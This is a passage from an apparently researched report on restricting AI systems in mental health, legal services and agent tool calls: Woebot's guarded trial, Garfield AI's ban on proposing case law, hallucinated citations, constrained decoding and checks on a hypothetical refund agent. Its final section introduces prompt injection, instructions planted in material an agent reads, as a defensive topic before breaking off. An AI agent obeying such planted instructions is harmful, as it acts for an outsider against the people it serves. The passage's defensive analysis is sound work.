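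3. **Instructions.** The prompt told the model not to diagnose, give medical advice, use offensive language or answer off-topic questions. If the model could not answer, it was to write "Sorry, let's try again" and repeat its request.
4. **Content filter.** Microsoft's filter screened the prompt and the reply for harmful material, such as hateful language.
5. **Output check.** Software confirmed that the reply had the required format and contained no banned words.

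The model also worked only within a few set activities, such as challenging a negative thought or listing things to be grateful for. The trial therefore compared two restricted designs. It had no group that used an unguarded model, so it can't measure how much the checks contributed. Campellone and colleagues suggest removing the layers one at a time to find out.

After the trial, two team members checked each of the 2,207 generated replies against four rules: no advice, no diagnosis, no offensive language and no answers to off-topic questions. They found no violations. Neither group had a serious adverse event.

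Four replies were undesirable but broke no rule. Three were in Spanish, after one user had written in Spanish. The paper's discussion calls these three a "guardrail break", although its results section lists no failures. In the fourth case, a user wrote only that they felt hungover, and the model replied that a hangover "can mean having a good time and creating memories".

That could be harmful for someone struggling with alcohol to read, but it passes all four rules because it contains no diagnosis or offensive word. The 100% success rate measures whether the replies obeyed those rules, not whether they suited the person. The team did not review the rules-based replies in the same way, so the trial doesn't show which version produced more unsuitable replies.

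### How much 2,207 clean replies can establish

There were no violations in 2,207 replies, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.14%, or about one in 740. The trial produced an average of roughly 27 generated replies per user. If 100,000 people used the chatbot that much, there could be up to about 3,700 violations.

The Woebot trial could have missed a failure rate similar to the one that led NEDA to shut Tessa down. If all 25,000 messages from the weekend of Tessa's failures were its own, about one in 1,000 was harmful. A chatbot with that rate would have about an 11% chance of producing no harmful messages in the trial's 2,207 replies. If half of the 25,000 messages came from users, Tessa's rate was nearer one in 500, and the chance falls to about 1%. However, Tessa's users were pressing it much harder that weekend than Woebot's were in the trial.

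The replies also came from only 81 people, and one person's replies are not independent tests. The upper limit on the share of users who would receive at least one rule-breaking reply in two weeks is 3.7%.

Campellone and colleagues excluded the people at greatest risk from the trial, namely anyone with a suicidal plan or intent, or a suicide attempt in the past year. In the generative group, the crisis check flagged concerning language 19 times, but the paper doesn't report how many such messages the check missed. The public Woebot app offered a helpline when a CBS News correspondent combined a hopeless remark with a phrase about jumping off a bridge, but not when the correspondent used the phrase alone.

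All 15 authors worked for Woebot Health, which paid for the trial, and members of the study team judged the replies. The generative version ran on text-davinci-003 and text-curie-001, which much stronger models have since replaced. Newer models might follow the rules more reliably or fail in different ways, so the 98% figure and the clean record may not apply to them.

### The end of the app and later evidence

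The generative version never reached the public, and the scripted app has since shut down. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reported in April that the company would retire the app on 30 June. *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reported that the company's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. The company had this problem even before it tried to add generative features, so having people write every reply had not made authorisation easy. The FDA had also issued no guidance on testing products based on language models.

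Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025) describes a November 2025 meeting where an FDA advisory committee discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot for depression. According to the FDA's summary of the meeting, one speaker listed missed crises and inadequate therapeutic content among the hazards. Scripted chatbots also have both problems.

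By July 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, none for mental health. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* describes a diabetes app that the agency cleared. In the app, a language model talks to the patient and a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose. This reverses Tessa's original design, in which software interpreted the message and people controlled the wording.

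There is now some evidence that a generative chatbot can help patients. Associated Press' *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* describes a trial in which people who used a chatbot called Therabot had meaningfully lower symptoms after eight weeks than people who did not. A human monitored every interaction and stepped in when a reply was harmful or not based on evidence. The result supports generated replies under constant supervision, which would be expensive for an app with a million users.

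Scripted chatbots have continued to show benefits in narrow uses. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* tested ED ESSI, a rule-based chatbot that gives one 30-minute session to people waiting for eating disorder treatment. When a treatment place came up within three months, 28 of 30 people in the chatbot group took it, compared with 21 of 30 in the control group. A single session on one subject leaves users fewer chances to type something the script's writers did not foresee.

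Neither trial compared generated replies with prewritten ones. Some developers have abandoned generated replies for people in crisis. Joe Braidwood, who co-founded the therapy chatbot Yara AI, closed it in 2025 and called AI "dangerous" for someone contemplating suicide, according to Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025).

### How state laws treat scripted replies

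Some American states now distinguish between the two designs. The Utah Legislature (2025) defined a "mental health chatbot" as one that uses generative AI, and excluded technology that only provides scripted output. A bill in the Kentucky General Assembly (2026) contains the same exclusion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026) lists bills in Pennsylvania and Louisiana that also exclude scripted output.

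Utah's definition would have excluded the original Tessa from the law. Cass's upgrade could have made Tessa subject to the law, including the duties on disclosure, advertising and data that Quartz (2026) describes, without NEDA knowing. The exclusion also treats scripted replies as lower risk. That is reasonable for a guided meditation, which doesn't depend on what the user types, but less reasonable for a chatbot that has to interpret messages like "Don't eat".

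Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, with fines of up to $10,000. In *An Illinois AI therapy ban*, levon003 (2025) interprets the law's definition of AI as broad enough to cover simple if-then rules. Under that interpretation, a product would not be exempt just because all its replies were written in advance. In 2026, five more states passed laws restricting AI therapy chatbots (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*).

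## A law firm whose AI may not propose case law

Garfield AI, an English law firm, gives its software more freedom than Tessa had under its original designers, who controlled every sentence it could show. A language model helps to draft letters and court documents, but the system may not propose case law, the earlier court decisions that lawyers cite to support an argument. In 2025, Garfield AI became the first firm that the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, had authorised to provide legal services purely through AI. The SRA describes case law as a high-risk area for "hallucinations", false content that a model presents as fact.

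### From an unpaid invoice to the court door

Garfield helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. It acts only for the person who is owed money, according to New Law Journal. Its co-founder Philip Young, a former commercial litigator, had the idea after helping his brother-in-law, a plumber, chase customers who would not pay.

In The Geek in Review's *Philip Young of Garfield AI* (2025), Young describes how a claim proceeds. Suppose a plumber is owed £2,400 for a new boiler.

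1. **Documents.** He uploads the invoice and any written contract, and the software extracts the relevant facts.
2. **Eligibility.** The system turns the claim away if it exceeds £10,000, if the legal time limit has passed, or if the contract sends disputes to arbitration. It also looks up a company's solvency in the public register.
3. **Letter.** The plumber can send a polite reminder for £2 or a formal demand for £7.50, prices given in Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. The letter tells the customer that Garfield is an AI system.
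4. **Claim.** If the customer still does not pay, the system drafts the claim and sends it to the court electronically. If the customer ignores the claim, it applies for judgment by default.
5. **Defence.** If the customer disputes the debt, the system drafts a response and prepares the papers for trial, including a skeleton argument, which is a written outline of the case. The plumber or a barrister has to speak at the hearing.

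The client must approve each step. Young estimates that only 2–5% of such claims are defended, so most never reach the stage where case law would matter much.

Garfield combines a language model with an expert system, a program that applies rules written by people. In the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*, Young says the expert system controls the model and limits what it can do. His co-founder Daniel Long says ordinary code, rather than the model, checks conditions such as the £10,000 limit. Like MEDIC's stopping rules, these checks do not depend on the model detecting its own mistakes.

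The SRA's statement does not explain how the software enforces the bar on case law. Rules that determine which document comes next do not stop a model from writing a case name in it. A second program could search each draft for citations and withhold any that contained one. This would enforce the bar more strictly than an instruction in the prompt.

### Who checks the documents and who answers for them

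The client's approval is a good check on facts. The plumber knows whether he fitted the boiler and what the customer agreed to pay. Garfield also shows him the details it has extracted, such as a company number from the invoice that it took to be his, so that he can correct any mistakes. But he may not notice if a draft miscalculates interest or concedes a point he could have won.

The SRA holds named solicitors legally responsible for all of the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong. The firm must also carry insurance, which can compensate a client for a mistake but does not make mistakes less likely.

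At the launch, Young told the Law Gazette that he was checking every output himself but planned to check only samples once he was confident in the results. In April 2026, *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) reported that a lawyer still checked documents created with a language model before they went out. Young said that the lawyers rarely had to change anything, and that human review might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit".

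Rare corrections may only reflect less careful checking, as with the falling number of edits at Amazon Pharmacy. Garfield could test this by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many its lawyers catch. Young says the SRA told him that performing at the level of a reasonably competent person was good enough, but nobody seems to have published a comparison with such a person.

### The record since authorisation

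In 2026, Garfield won its first trial. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that a freelance consultant, Tamires Camal Taquidir, recovered £7,000 in unpaid fees after a three-hour hearing, and that the judge dismissed a counterclaim. Garfield had produced the papers, including four witness statements, and a barrister argued the case.

The trial did little to test the ban on the AI proposing case law. The barrister said the dispute was about whether an oral agreement existed and what its terms were, which is largely a question of fact. He also could have cited any cases he needed. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* notes that the judgment is unreported, so outsiders can't read how the judge used Garfield's documents.

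The firm says clients have started more than 600 claims and that it has recovered or resolved more than £500,000 in just over a year. This is roughly £830 per claim started. The success rate cannot be calculated from the firm's figures because they omit the total amount claimed and the number of claims that failed. "Resolved" may include debts a client settled for less than the full amount.

No study appears to have measured whether Garfield's mistakes harm its clients or the people they pursue, who could receive a demand for the wrong amount or lose by default if they ignore a faulty claim.

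### Invented cases and misused ones

A citation can fail because the case does not exist. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. This mistake is easy to expose because anyone who looks for the case will fail to find it.

A citation can also name a real case that does not support the point. In a hypothetical claim for payment for a boiler, a brief might cite a decision as holding that a customer who keeps using a boiler must pay the full price, when the judge had reduced the price because of poor workmanship. The name, date and court would all be correct, so only someone who read the decision would discover that it helps the customer.

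A lawyer can remove the obvious sign of a false citation without correcting the citation. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which opponents complained of invented quotations in a brief. The lawyer admitted using generative AI to revise the brief without checking the citations, then filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

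Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, distinguishes two further errors. A brief may correctly cite a real case that a later court has overturned, or concede a point the client did not need to give up. A lookup tool can detect invented cases, and a citator, which tracks how later courts have treated a decision, can detect overturned ones. Detecting a misused case takes careful reading, and recognizing a needless concession takes a lawyer who knows the client's position.

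### What the count of court cases measures

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps the main public database of these incidents. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Charlotin counts decisions in which a court dealt with AI-generated false content, typically fake citations but also other kinds of argument. One decision may involve many false citations, and a filing that nobody challenged will not appear. Some entries record only a warning, and a few concern alleged AI use that was never confirmed.

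Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October and found that most of its American entries (885 of 1,492) involved people representing themselves, while 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by October.

The overall number of cases now seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and he does not consider hallucinations a major problem because there are so few cases.

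The counts for the latest quarters are probably incomplete, though. The database held 2,184 cases on 10 October, so it grew by 150 in about six weeks. Only 117 cases fell in the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions belonged to earlier periods. More late additions could shrink or remove the decline.

Britain has fewer recorded cases. By October, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases in his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

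The type of error may also be changing. *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) reports that invented citations were still the most common type up to December 2025, though misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court as observing in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or statements of law. Better models may invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, which courts are less likely to notice. The number of recorded errors could therefore fall while the share of errors that go undetected grows.

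### What a closed list of cases can rule out

Garfield avoids both kinds of citation error by not proposing case law. A legal research tool can't leave out case law, but it can restrict its citations to a database of real cases. Free Law Project, the American charity that published Hicks's guide, offers a service that compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it can't find. A developer could run this check on a finished draft, or use constrained decoding to block unlisted citations as the model writes.

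Either method can block an invented case as an out-of-set error, as long as the software enforces the restriction and the database is accurate. The database must also be nearly complete, or the tool will reject genuine decisions. A real case that is misused will still pass because it is in the database.

Restricting citations while the model writes could make errors harder to find. Suppose a model writes 100 citations without restriction, and six cite invented cases while four misuse real ones. A lookup afterwards flags the six but misses the other four. If the software instead permits only listed cases, the model might replace each invented case with a real one that does not support the point. All ten errors would then involve real cases, and the lookup would flag none of them.

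| Method | Invented cases | Misused cases | Errors left after a lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, then lookup | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Only listed cases permitted | 0 | 10 | 10 |

This is the worst case, since some of the replacements could turn out to be sound. The danger is greatest when the model must cite something. Letting it write "no supporting case found" would give it another way to finish the sentence, and a lawyer would know where to look. The six flags in the first method already provide that warning.

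### Research tools connected to legal databases

Commercial legal research tools mostly use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a collection of legal documents, gives the results to a language model, and asks it to answer from them. This makes real cases easier to cite but does not guarantee that the answer agrees with them.

The best-known test is *Hallucination-Free?*, published in 2025 by Magesh and colleagues in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*. They put just over 200 legal questions, fixed in advance, to three commercial tools (Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and to GPT-4 without a legal database. Some questions contained a false premise. Reviewers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it, so the measure covers misused cases as well as invented ones.

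The commercial tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, a range that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) also cites. Westlaw's tool had the highest rate of the three, while GPT-4 hallucinated on 43%. Access to a database therefore seems to have reduced hallucinations but not eliminated them. The comparison does not isolate the database's effect, because the commercial tools may also have used different models and prompts.

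A low hallucination rate did not make a tool useful either. Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate was at the bottom of the range, but it gave incomplete answers or none to more than 60% of the questions, so a lawyer would often have had to start again elsewhere.

These results are for 2024 products, and some questions were deliberately difficult, so the results don't show how often a current tool misleads a lawyer in ordinary work. But Vaquill AI describes *Farris*, an April 2026 case in which a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. The appeals court warned that errors remain possible even with tools from trusted legal technology companies.

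A newer test, published by the legal AI company Harvey in 2026, examined whole briefs using real court records. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Because Harvey tested briefs rather than answers to research questions, its results can't show how far the 17% to 33% rate has fallen, but they show that current models still make errors that a search for nonexistent cases would miss.

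### Forcing correct references in Turkish legal documents

An experiment on Turkish legal documents tested a narrower kind of citation. *Guided Decoding and Its Critical Role in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) gave two large open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B, a question and retrieved documents. The models had to answer the question and cite each document they had used by its identifier, a long string of numbers, letters and punctuation. A program then extracted the identifiers and compared them with the correct ones.

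The study compared three tools for constrained decoding: Outlines, XGrammar and LM Format Enforcer. Each model saw either no worked examples, one or two before the question. A summary by the research team, also titled *Guided Decoding and Its Critical Role in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gives these shares of outputs with the required structure when there was one example:

- **Outlines:** about 93%
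- **LM Format Enforcer:** 78–93%
- **XGrammar:** 60–78%

With two examples, Outlines produced the right structure about 97% of the time. An ideal mask would do so every time, so these tools or the rules given to them did not fully enforce the structure.

False references were much rarer. The summary's table gives the following ranges across the three tools.

| Worked examples | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.3 70B |
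|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49–0.65% | 3.06–3.20% |
| One | 0.32–0.73% | 0.24–0.53% |
| Two | 0.12–0.30% | 0.06–0.48% |

For Llama, adding one example made far more difference than changing the tool. The text of the same summary contradicts the table, giving false-reference rates of 100% for Outlines and 99.3% for XGrammar with no examples. The table is the better guide because it matches the paper's own figures for LM Format Enforcer, but the conflict is a reason to treat all these rates with caution.

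A system with a low rate of false references can also miss many real ones. With Llama and one example, XGrammar missed 2,000 more references than the best tools did in a part of the dataset with 2,482 references, though its false-reference rate there was only 0.53%. A lawyer using that system would have seen few wrong sources but often had no source to check.

The study compared the tools with one another rather than with free text, so it can't show that constrained decoding reduced false references. It also measured whether the model named the right document, which is easier than describing it correctly. A model could give the correct identifier for a judgment and then report the opposite of what the judge decided.

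### Alaska's probate chatbot

The Alaska court system's chatbot, the Alaska Virtual Assistant, is less restricted than Garfield. It answers questions about probate, the legal process for dealing with a dead person's property. It replies in free text based on the court's own material and is intended mostly for people without a lawyer.

NBC News reported in January 2026 that the project should have taken three months but had taken more than a year. In testing, the chatbot used information from outside the court's material with every model the team tried. When asked where to get legal help, it suggested contacting the alumni network of an Alaska law school, but the state has no law school. Even when its sources are limited, a model writing free text can still draw on anything it learned in training.

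The team also removed the condolences from the chatbot's replies because testers were tired of them. The team began with 91 test questions but cut the list to 16 because checking the answers took too long. The 16 included questions the chatbot had previously got wrong, difficult questions and common ones.

A short list of hard questions is useful for finding faults, but passing it is weak evidence of safety. Even if the chatbot answered 16 independent questions perfectly, its true error rate could be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. Answering all 91 correctly would have lowered that limit to about 3%.

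The court also narrowed its goals for the chatbot. Stacey Marz, its administrative director, told NBC News that the court had hoped the chatbot could match the help that staff give people at its self-help centre, but that inaccurate and incomplete answers had undermined its confidence. At the time of that report, the court planned to launch the chatbot in late January 2026.

If the court's chatbot had been limited to vetted text, as some mental health chatbots are, it could not have invented a law school. The court could have written one answer about where to get legal help and shown it unchanged. But probate questions often combine several facts, such as a house, an unpaid debt and a missing will, and prepared answers would not cover every combination. Garfield has an easier task because a debt claim follows a known sequence, and the system can reject claims that do not fit it.

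### When the system cannot answer

The bar on case law does little harm to most clients, since few small debt claims depend on precedent. It matters more when a customer's defence rests on a legal point. If the defence cites a decision that seems to excuse payment, the plumber needs to know whether that decision applies and whether there is a case against it. Hiring a lawyer may not be worthwhile for £2,400, because the loser of a small claim generally does not pay the winner's legal costs.

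He may then search the internet or ask a general chatbot, and could put a false case before a judge even though Garfield did not propose it. Even a professional can make this mistake. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a report that a senior English prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court, and that the Guardian understood it came from an AI answer in an internet search.

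A system's safety therefore depends partly on what it does when it reaches its limits. After the trial win, a Law Gazette columnist asked Garfield's chat some stock interview questions. It replied to one that it was not a lawyer and could not give legal advice, and recommended instructing a solicitor. It replied to the others that it did not know the answer, and suggested contacting support. The questions had nothing to do with debt, so the replies do not show how the chat handles a real client's legal problem.

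The limits can also be hard for a client to understand. The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm* reports that Garfield says on its website that it does not advise on the merits of a case. Yet the system checks whether a claim is valid and recommends the next step. A client could easily take "you can bring this claim" to mean "you are likely to win".

LawFairy, an immigration firm that the SRA authorised in February 2026, restricts its system further. Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA* reports that the system uses no generative AI and follows coded rules, so the same facts always give the same result. It can't invent a case, but Sönke Lund, a lawyer quoted by Thomas, warns that such a system may miss an exception or a discretion that its rules do not include. An applicant could then receive a clear report that they are ineligible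 when a human adviser would have seen a way to apply.

LawFairy's users can bring in a regulated adviser at any stage, and the system flags cases that call for judgement. Consumers who want advice after their £149 eligibility report will go to partner law firms. This is a better escape option than a bare refusal, but only for people who can afford the adviser.

For someone who would otherwise have a lawyer, a narrow system that stops at its limits is usually safer than a broad one that guesses. The choice is harder for people who would otherwise have no help. Young cites survey estimates of between £6 billion and more than £23 billion a year in uncollected small debts in England, and Taquidir could not have afforded lawyers to prepare her case. A tool that handles the routine part of such claims could do a lot of good even if it refuses every question about precedent. It would do more if,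 with each refusal, it told the user what was missing and where to find free or affordable advice on that point.

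## Schema-checked calls to web services

Garfield's clients approve each step before a letter or claim goes out. A software agent often acts without such approval, so a refund or a cancelled booking can take effect before anyone has read the request. The main model providers now offer to guarantee the format of these requests. This prevents requests that a service could not process, but an agent can still send a correctly formatted request for the wrong action.

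### How an agent makes a call

A language model produces only text, so it can't refund a payment by itself. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* and OpenAI's *Function calling* describe the same basic sequence.

1. **Definition.** The developer gives the model a list of tools. Each has a name, a description and a schema for its arguments, which are the values it needs.
2. **Call.** The model either answers in text or writes a call, such as "refund" with the order number 7731 and the amount 50.
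3. **Execution.** The developer's program reads the call and runs the matching code.
4. **Result.** The program sends the outcome back to the model, which writes a reply or another call.

Because the developer's program carries out the call, it can inspect or refuse any call first.

By default, OpenAI's models decide whether to call a tool. A developer can set this to "required", which makes the model call at least one. This is a forced choice unless one of the tools is an escape option, such as passing the case to a person.

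### What strict mode guarantees

Strict mode applies constrained decoding to tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, this guarantees a valid tool name and arguments that match the schema. If a booking tool needs a whole number of passengers, the model returns the number 2, not the word "two". The exceptions for refusals, capitalisation and output that reaches the token limit still apply.

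Anthropic does not allow strict mode for its computer and browser toolsets, so when an agent uses them to click through a refund form, its calls are not guaranteed to match the schema. Anthropic also limits each request to 20 strict tools and advises developers with many tools to reserve strict mode for those where a schema violation would cause real problems.

OpenAI recommends always turning strict mode on, but a developer who leaves the setting out may not get it. The Chat Completions interface leaves strict mode off by default. The Responses interface tries to convert the schema to strict form. If it can't, it falls back to "best effort" and marks the tool as not strict in its reply. Strict mode also switches off when a fine-tuned model (one that a customer has trained further) calls several functions in one turn.

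Schemas also don't always enforce numerical limits. OpenAI does not support a minimum or maximum on fine-tuned models. Anthropic's decoder never enforces them, so its software libraries mostly move the limits into the field's description, where the model can read them. Some libraries then check the finished output against the original limits. In Google's example of a tool for dimming a light, the range of 0 to 100 appears only in the description, so the schema would accept 900.

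### Turning a service's specification into a rule

*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write code that sends requests to web services. Its main dataset has 395 tasks, one for each operation offered by Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. One task is to save an Asana project as a template and make it public to its team. Another 28 tasks are based on real code for 11 services.

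The researchers tested 24 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, including versions of Code Llama, StarCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder. They also tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but could not apply their constraints to these closed models.

They ran each request in a closed environment and compared it with the correct one. A request could fail in several ways:

- The code does not run.
- The endpoint does not exist. An endpoint is a web address combined with a method, such as GET for reading data or POST for sending it.
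- The endpoint exists but does something else.
- The request includes a parameter that the endpoint does not accept.
- A parameter is missing, unnecessary or has the wrong value.

Many web services publish a machine-readable specification of their endpoints and parameters. Maninger and colleagues wrote software that converts these specifications into regular expressions, which are patterns that text must match. The decoder blocks any token that would break the pattern. Once the model has written "post", it can choose only addresses that accept POST. After the address, it can use only that endpoint's parameters, and each value must have the right type. The model also can't close the list of parameters until it has included every required one.

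The patterns do not enforce numerical ranges. Some limits appear only in the prose of a specification, where software can't readily check them. In Google Calendar's, for example, the maximum of 250 for one parameter is given in an ordinary sentence.

For comparison, the researchers tried retrieval, which searches the specification for the five endpoints most relevant to the task and adds their documentation to the prompt. The right endpoint was among the five for about 95% of tasks.

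### Results with documentation and with constraints

The models either wrote the complete request or received the correct endpoint and filled in only the arguments. The table gives averages for the open models on the 395 tasks.

| Method | Correct complete requests | Correct when filling in arguments | Requests with an invented endpoint (complete) or parameter (arguments only) |
|---|---|---|---|
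| Prompt alone | 13% | 26% | 31% and 39% |
| Retrieval | 22% | About the same | 82% and 60% fewer |
| Constrained decoding | 28% | 57% | None |
| Both | 43% more than with constraints alone | 14% fewer than with constraints alone | None |

The 13% excludes seven models that wrote no working code for complete requests. These models did produce working code with constraints, so the averages for complete requests do not all cover the same models. But in both versions of the task, constrained decoding improved every model it could be applied to. With constraints, Code Llama 70B filled in the arguments correctly in 72% of tasks, compared with 59% for unconstrained GPT-4o.

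Retrieval helped models find the right endpoint, but it also led them to add optional parameters the task did not need. For example, the models often included a setting that makes Asana's replies easier for people to read, which appeared in the documentation for every endpoint. This setting is harmless, but an unnecessary "notify customer" setting might not be.

On the 28 real tasks, constraints again removed all invented endpoints and parameters. Average accuracy rose, but 6 of 23 models did worse on complete requests and 3 did worse on arguments. Constraints also cut generation speed from about 30 to between 7 and 10 tokens per second. Maninger and colleagues attribute the slowdown to their unoptimised prototype and point to other tools that cause almost none.

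### How many errors a schema can prevent

A schema can only prevent errors that break it. The averages for filling in arguments give a rough division of 100 requests:

| Outcome | Prompt alone | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 26 | 57 |
| Includes an invented parameter | 39 | 0 |
| Runs with permitted parameters but is wrong | 33 | 28 |
| Does not run | 2 | 15 |

Of the 74 requests that failed without constraints, 41 (about 55%) either did not run or used an invented parameter, which are errors a schema could prevent. The share of preventable failures may be somewhat higher, because some of the other 33 requests may have broken the specification in another way, such as by leaving out a required parameter.

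With constraints, 43 requests still failed, and 28 of those were valid but wrong. More requests also failed to run, possibly because masking distorted the models' choices. For an agent, a request that fails to run is usually safer than a wrong one that runs, because the program can detect the failure and try again or ask a person.

These proportions probably do not apply to current agents. The models tested are old and were not trained to follow instructions, and writing a web request in code is harder than filling in a short tool call. A stronger model should produce fewer malformed calls, which leaves less for a schema to fix.

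Verma's test of tool calls, described earlier, supports this. Llama 3.1 8B made no invalid calls for the schema to fix, and invalid calls were only about a third of Qwen3-8B's failures. If enforcing the schema left Qwen's other calls unchanged, about two thirds of its formerly invalid calls became valid but wrong. A program that would have rejected those calls before would now carry them out.

### Rules that fit the model or the task badly

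The proof that masking can't lower accuracy assumes that the rule permits the correct answer. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, studied what happens when a rule forbids some correct answers. They used an existing tool that checks TypeScript code as a model writes it. The tool does not support some valid TypeScript features, such as calling a function before defining it.

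In one task, the program had to count even and odd palindromes, numbers that read the same in both directions. Without the constraint, a model called a function named "isPalindrome" and defined it further down, which TypeScript allows. Under the constraint, the model could write "is" but not the rest of the name, so it wrote "isNaN", an existing function that tests whether something is not a number. The finished program was valid code but did not count palindromes. In other cases, the same substitution led the model to repeat itself until it ran out of time or tokens.

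The TypeScript compiler accepted 4,231 programs that the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, wrote without constraints, but the checking tool would have rejected 982 of them. Across six models, unconstrained code nearly always solved more problems than constrained code. Qwen 2.5 32B solved 82.3% of one problem set without constraints and 72.3% with them.

The researchers tested whether the rule pushed models towards unusual programs by calculating the probability each model assigned to the programs it wrote. At a low-randomness setting, the constrained programs were significantly less probable than the unconstrained ones on about 22% of tasks and more probable on 2%. For Gemma 2 2B, the probabilities did not differ meaningfully on problems it solved both with and without the rule. The unlikely programs were therefore mostly failures, especially those that ran out of time.

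Even a trivial restriction can sharply reduce accuracy. The researchers asked models to write configuration files in TOML, a format that allows an optional space before each equals sign. A rule that permitted all valid TOML syntax raised Gemma 2 2B's share of exactly correct files from 31.3% to 48.1% and left Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B's at 62.5%. When the rule also banned the optional space, the larger model's share fell to 1.9%. About 97% of its attempts hit the time or token limit, so software would have detected most of these failures. The palindrome program is more dangerous because it runs and returns a wrong answer. Training a model to fit the TypeScript tool's rules reduced the losses, but constrained code still did no better than unconstrained code.

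A tool call can match its schema and still be empty or wrong. Anthropic warns that if a developer defines a field as a dictionary, a type that accepts labels not known in advance, Anthropic's Python library sends a schema that allows only an empty object. A refund tool with such a field for "details" would receive a valid but empty object in that field every time. OpenAI warns that a poorly designed grammar can produce long or repetitive output that is valid in form but wrong in meaning.

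### A refund of up to $500

In a hypothetical example, a customer returns a $50 kettle to an online shop. The shop's agent has a refund tool that takes an order number and an amount from 0 to 500.

The schema does not allow a refund of $5,000, but the result of attempting one depends on how the software enforces the limit. If it checks the finished call, it rejects 5000 and can send the case to a person. If it masks tokens during decoding, the model may write "500" and finish the call there because the final zero is blocked. The customer then receives $500 for a $50 kettle. Masking has made an obvious mistake look plausible, so checking the finished call is safer when an amount far above the limit should raise an alarm.

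The limit also applies to each call separately, so ten calls could still pay out $5,000. OpenAI lets developers restrict the model to one call per turn by turning off parallel calls, but the model can make another call on the next turn.

The agent could also refund the wrong customer, refund the same kettle twice, or refund an item that the shop's policy excludes, all with calls that fully satisfy the schema. Catching each of these errors requires a check that uses information from outside the schema.

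OpenAI advises developers not to ask the model for values their program already has. In its example, the refund tool takes no order number, and the program supplies the number of the order the customer selected earlier. The model then can't mistype the number or copy it from another conversation. The refund will still go to the wrong person if the program has the wrong record open.

Before the shop pays a refund, ordinary code can enforce permission rules by checking that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that the total refunded will not exceed the price, and that the item is still within the return period. Checking the total prevents a second full refund for the same item. The shop should also give each request a unique key, so that a retry after a lost connection does not trigger a second payment. These rules work only if the shop's records are correct and up to date.

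Some policies depend on facts that are not in any record, such as whether a kettle arrived broken. A member of staff can check these facts before confirming the call by looking at a photograph or asking a question. To catch other errors, they need to see the customer's name, the order, the amount and any earlier refunds. A screen that shows only "Approve refund of $50?" gives them little to check.

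| Error | Schema | Order number supplied by code | Permission rules | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 in one call | Blocks that amount | No effect | Stop it if they compare the amount with the price | Can catch it |
| Wrong customer | Misses it | Prevents it if the right record is open | Stop it if they check who owns the order | Can catch it if the screen shows both names |
| Duplicate refund | Misses it | Misses it | Stop it if they check past refunds | Can catch it if the screen shows past refunds |
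| Refund against policy | Misses it | Misses it | Stop it if the records contain the relevant facts | Can catch it and judge exceptions |

Requiring staff to confirm every refund would remove most of the benefit of using an agent, and staff who approve hundreds of correct refunds may stop reading the requests. The shop could let the permission rules approve small, routine refunds and send large or disputed ones to staff. It would then have to recheck a random sample of the automatic refunds to estimate how many were valid but wrong.

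## Agents limited to listed actions and typed data

A refund agent can make mistakes on its own, but an outsider can also cause them on purpose through prompt injection, which means putting instructions to the agent in material it reads. Developers can train a model to ignore such instructions. They can also limit the effects the instructions can have, so that even a model that obeys them can do little damage.

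### An instruction inside an email

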